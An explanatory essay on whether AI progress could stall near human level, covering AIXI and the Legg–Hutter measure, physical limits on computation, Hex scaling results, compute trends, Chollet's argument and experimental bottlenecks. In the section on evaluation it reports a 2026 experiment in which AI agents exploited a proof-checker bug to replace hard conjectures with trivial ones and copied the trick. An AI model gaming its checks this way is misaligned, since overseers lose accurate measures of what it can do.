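Nobody can build AIXI, and researchers can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, because no general procedure can tell which programs will run forever, as Turing proved in 1936. Even without that obstacle, AIXI's planning would take far too much computation. If each step offers ten actions and ten possible observations, the next 20 steps can go in 10^40 ways.

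Hutter also defined a version that could run in principle. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that this version limits the length of the programs and the computing time for each step. But there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 bits, so it is not practical either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the measure into a usable test and acknowledged that this was not straightforward.

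The theory therefore shows that intelligence, defined this way, has a maximum that real machines can approach but not reach. It doesn't show how far people are below that maximum.

### Objections to the measure

The score depends on the reference machine. On a different machine, the button environment might take 12 bits to describe and chess only 2. The chess specialist would then score 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.025, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the machine was simple.

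Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a poor choice of machine can harm AIXI more than it harms Solomonoff's predictor. The predictor sees the right answer after every guess and can correct itself, which limits the damage. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose that on some machine the shortest programs describe a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but never gives another reward if the agent departs from it. AIXI will then stick to the routine unless the routine seems almost worthless, so it will never learn that departing from it would not have ended the rewards.

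The routine could be any program a computer can run, even a useless one. Leike and Hutter proved that, depending on the choice of machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any program can score close to the maximum. They called the measure "entirely subjective".

A defender can reply that such machines are contrived and that we should use a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if "natural" means easy to simulate on some other machine, we still have to choose that other machine.

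Another objection is that we live in one world, not in all computable ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because a system that starts with knowledge of Earth would drive much better. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. They accept that the environments could be restricted to tasks that interest people, but this requires further assumptions about which tasks those are. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

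These objections make the formula a poor way to compare people with machines. They are less of a problem for the informal idea behind it, and Genewein and colleagues use the measure only informally, to make sense of a scale that continues past human level.

### What physics allows

The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defended this by saying that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But every real mind runs on a physical system, and physics limits what such a system can compute.

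Landauer's limit is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, E is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit, that power would pay for

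20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second

Bostrom's high estimate for the brain was 10^17 operations a second. If each operation erases one bit, physics would allow about 70,000 times as many on the brain's 20 watts. With Moravec's lower estimate of 10^14, the factor is 70 million. Real devices need more energy than the minimum to work reliably, so engineers may never come close. But a computer that avoids erasing information could in principle exceed these figures, and a machine can also use more power than a brain. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

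Two other limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit, the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant, is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of matter. Bekenstein's bound limits how much information fits in a region of a given size and energy. For something with the mass and size of a brain, it is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Both limits are so large that they are almost useless to an engineer.

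All these limits apply to computation, which is not the same as intelligence. Suppose a chess program uses no judgement and checks every possible continuation, and that a typical position has 35 legal moves. Looking ahead one more move by either player then takes 35 times as much work. Since 35³ is about 43,000 and 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, running 70,000 times as fast would let the program look ahead only three more moves. A better method could gain far more from the same computation, and no law of physics determines which methods exist. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) relates energy to ability, but only by replacing Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite list of chosen tasks.

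Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence: physics, the pace of events in the real world, the difficulty of moving and building things, incomplete knowledge, problems that need too much computation, and questions that logic cannot answer. They stress that the list rarely shows whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. A proof that a problem is hard usually applies to exact answers or to the worst case. No computer can search the whole of chess, so no machine will play *provably* perfect chess, but programs still play extremely well.

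### How much strength more computation buys

Board games show how ability grows with computation when the method stays the same. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, so he could see how far each network was from perfect play.

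The weakest networks played at random. Above that level, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until the networks reached perfect play. The table converts this rate into expected scores, assuming the game leaves enough room for improvement.

| Training computation | Elo gain | Expected score against the first player | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
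| 10 | 500 | 94.7% | 18 to 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 316 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 99.98% | 5,600 to 1 |

Whether these returns are diminishing depends on which column you look at. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the last. It adds less and less to the expected score, adds the same amount to the rating, and multiplies the odds by 18. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same point mathematically. If a rating rises with the logarithm of computation, then playing strength follows a power law. Nobody knows which column is the best guide to something like scientific ability, so we can't conclude much from the phrase "diminishing returns" alone.

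Jones suggested a simple model of why each gain takes a multiple of the computation the last one took. Suppose that each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. Good strategies are like high numbers in this model, because the better the one you have, the longer you must search to find a better one. A player with two draws wins two-thirds of the time against a player with one, which is roughly how often a Hex network beat an opponent with half its computation. Jones said the match might be a coincidence.

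*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same logarithmic pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, for both computation and network size. These are all small games with exact rules, and the pattern may not hold for tasks that depend on learning about the world.

Computation can also go into search during play. In Hex, a network with ten times the training could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. The extra training takes more computation at first, but the network can use what it has learned in every later game.

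Harder problems take more computation. In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A 9 × 9 board took about three hours on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days, and a 19 × 19 board, the size used in Go, nearly 100,000 years.

Steady progress on a logarithmic curve therefore requires computation to grow exponentially, as it has for about a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate tenfold growth a year by combining three trends. Each year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective. Spending can't rise that quickly for long, since another ten years would multiply it by more than 9,000. If spending levelled off and the other two trends continued, growth would fall to 4.5 times a year,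 and each year's step on a logarithmic scale would be about two-thirds as large.

Those trends also depend on research, which tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that once AI systems can do research, a company could run 18 times as many of them after little more than a year of growth in computing. This is a strong argument that AI could supply the extra thinking, but the additional AI researchers would still need experiments to learn from.

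### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

In a 2017 essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that improving a brain alone can't increase its intelligence without limit. A mind is adapted to a body, an environment and a culture, and it can't achieve much without them. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A person who grows up without other people does not even learn to speak.

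On this view, most human ability is stored in language, books, tools and institutions. No single person could have invented the computer from nothing, so Chollet saw no reason to expect a single AI to design a much better AI by itself. He added that civilization already improves itself. Science has more researchers and better tools every decade, but he thought its progress was roughly steady because each advance makes the next harder.

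The argument works well against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent by thinking in isolation, but it is a weaker reason to expect a ceiling near human level. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read, so a shared environment doesn't remove differences between minds. An AI also doesn't have to start without a culture, since human text gives it much of ours. And if most of our ability comes from culture, machines that can exchange and store what they learn faster than we can might also build on that culture faster.

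Genewein and colleagues partly agree with Chollet. They note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the right books. But they think AI systems could improve through culture and the division of labour, as well as through changes to their own code.

Chollet's claim about steady progress is harder to assess, because scientific progress has no agreed unit. In Hex, for example, the same results look like steady progress when measured in Elo points and explosive progress when measured in odds of winning.

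### Experiments that take as long as they take

A faster mind gains little when it has to wait for experiments or other physical processes. Suppose that developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of laboratory work and trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in a day and a half, but the laboratory work and trials would still take six years. Even infinitely fast thinking would not make the project twice as fast. In mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking, the same machine might be hundreds of times faster than people.

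Better thinking can also shorten the wait for experimental results. A good theory rules out bad experiments before anyone runs them, and a laboratory can run many experiments at once. Simulations can replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues think living things, economies and the weather are too complicated to simulate precisely enough. Even a much more intelligent researcher would need five years to test whether a treatment still works after five years.

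This limit affects how fast a superintelligence could learn about the world. It does not imply that the machine would stop at human level, since human scientists have to wait for the same experiments.

### Whether AI is likely to stop near human level

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau around human level, at least if we count what many AI systems can do together. Their main reason is that digital minds have advantages that grow with computation. The first two columns of the table below follow their list, and the third gives a case where each advantage would help less.

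| Advantage | What it allows | Where it helps less |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Questions that nobody has written about |
| Fast thinking | Far more reasoning in the same time | Work that has to wait for experiments |
| Large memory | Keeping large parts of the internet available | Problems that need a new idea |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer | Periods when computers stop improving |
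| Exact copying | Many trained experts on demand | Problems that do not divide into parts |
| Shared experience | Every copy learns from what one copy did | Skills that a system must practise for itself |

People already have weaker forms of some of these advantages, since they write things down and teach one another. But training a scientist takes decades, and some of a scientist's knowledge is lost when they die.

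The conclusion applies only to groups of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues accept that each individual system might stop near human level, perhaps because of the abstraction barrier. They do not know which problems large groups would be good at. They also list things that could slow or halt progress, including shortages of data, money and energy, flaws in today's methods, and a decision by governments to stop.

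Evaluation is another obstacle, because developers improve a system by measuring it, and measuring becomes difficult once the system is better than the people who write the tests. In one 2026 experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents was supposed to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Their measured performance rose without any improvement in their ability to prove theorems. Some of the other agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

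A critic could argue that many copies of an AI would not add up to a much greater intelligence. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly include a success. But if a thousand copies all think of the same approach, they may have little more chance than one. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether nearly identical AI systems can gain as much from working together as human experts, who differ in training and experience.

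The critic could add that a million machines should fairly be compared with a large organisation, not one person. Genewein and colleagues' own standard for superintelligence requires this comparison, and the copies would have to be fast enough to make up for the variety they lack to meet that standard.

A machine that thought exactly as well as a good scientist, but a thousand times faster, would be well above human level on any task that depends mostly on thinking. AI would stop near human level only if there were limits on its speed and the number of copies that could run, as well as on the quality of its ideas. Nothing in the physics of computation puts a limit on speed or the number of copies near human level.
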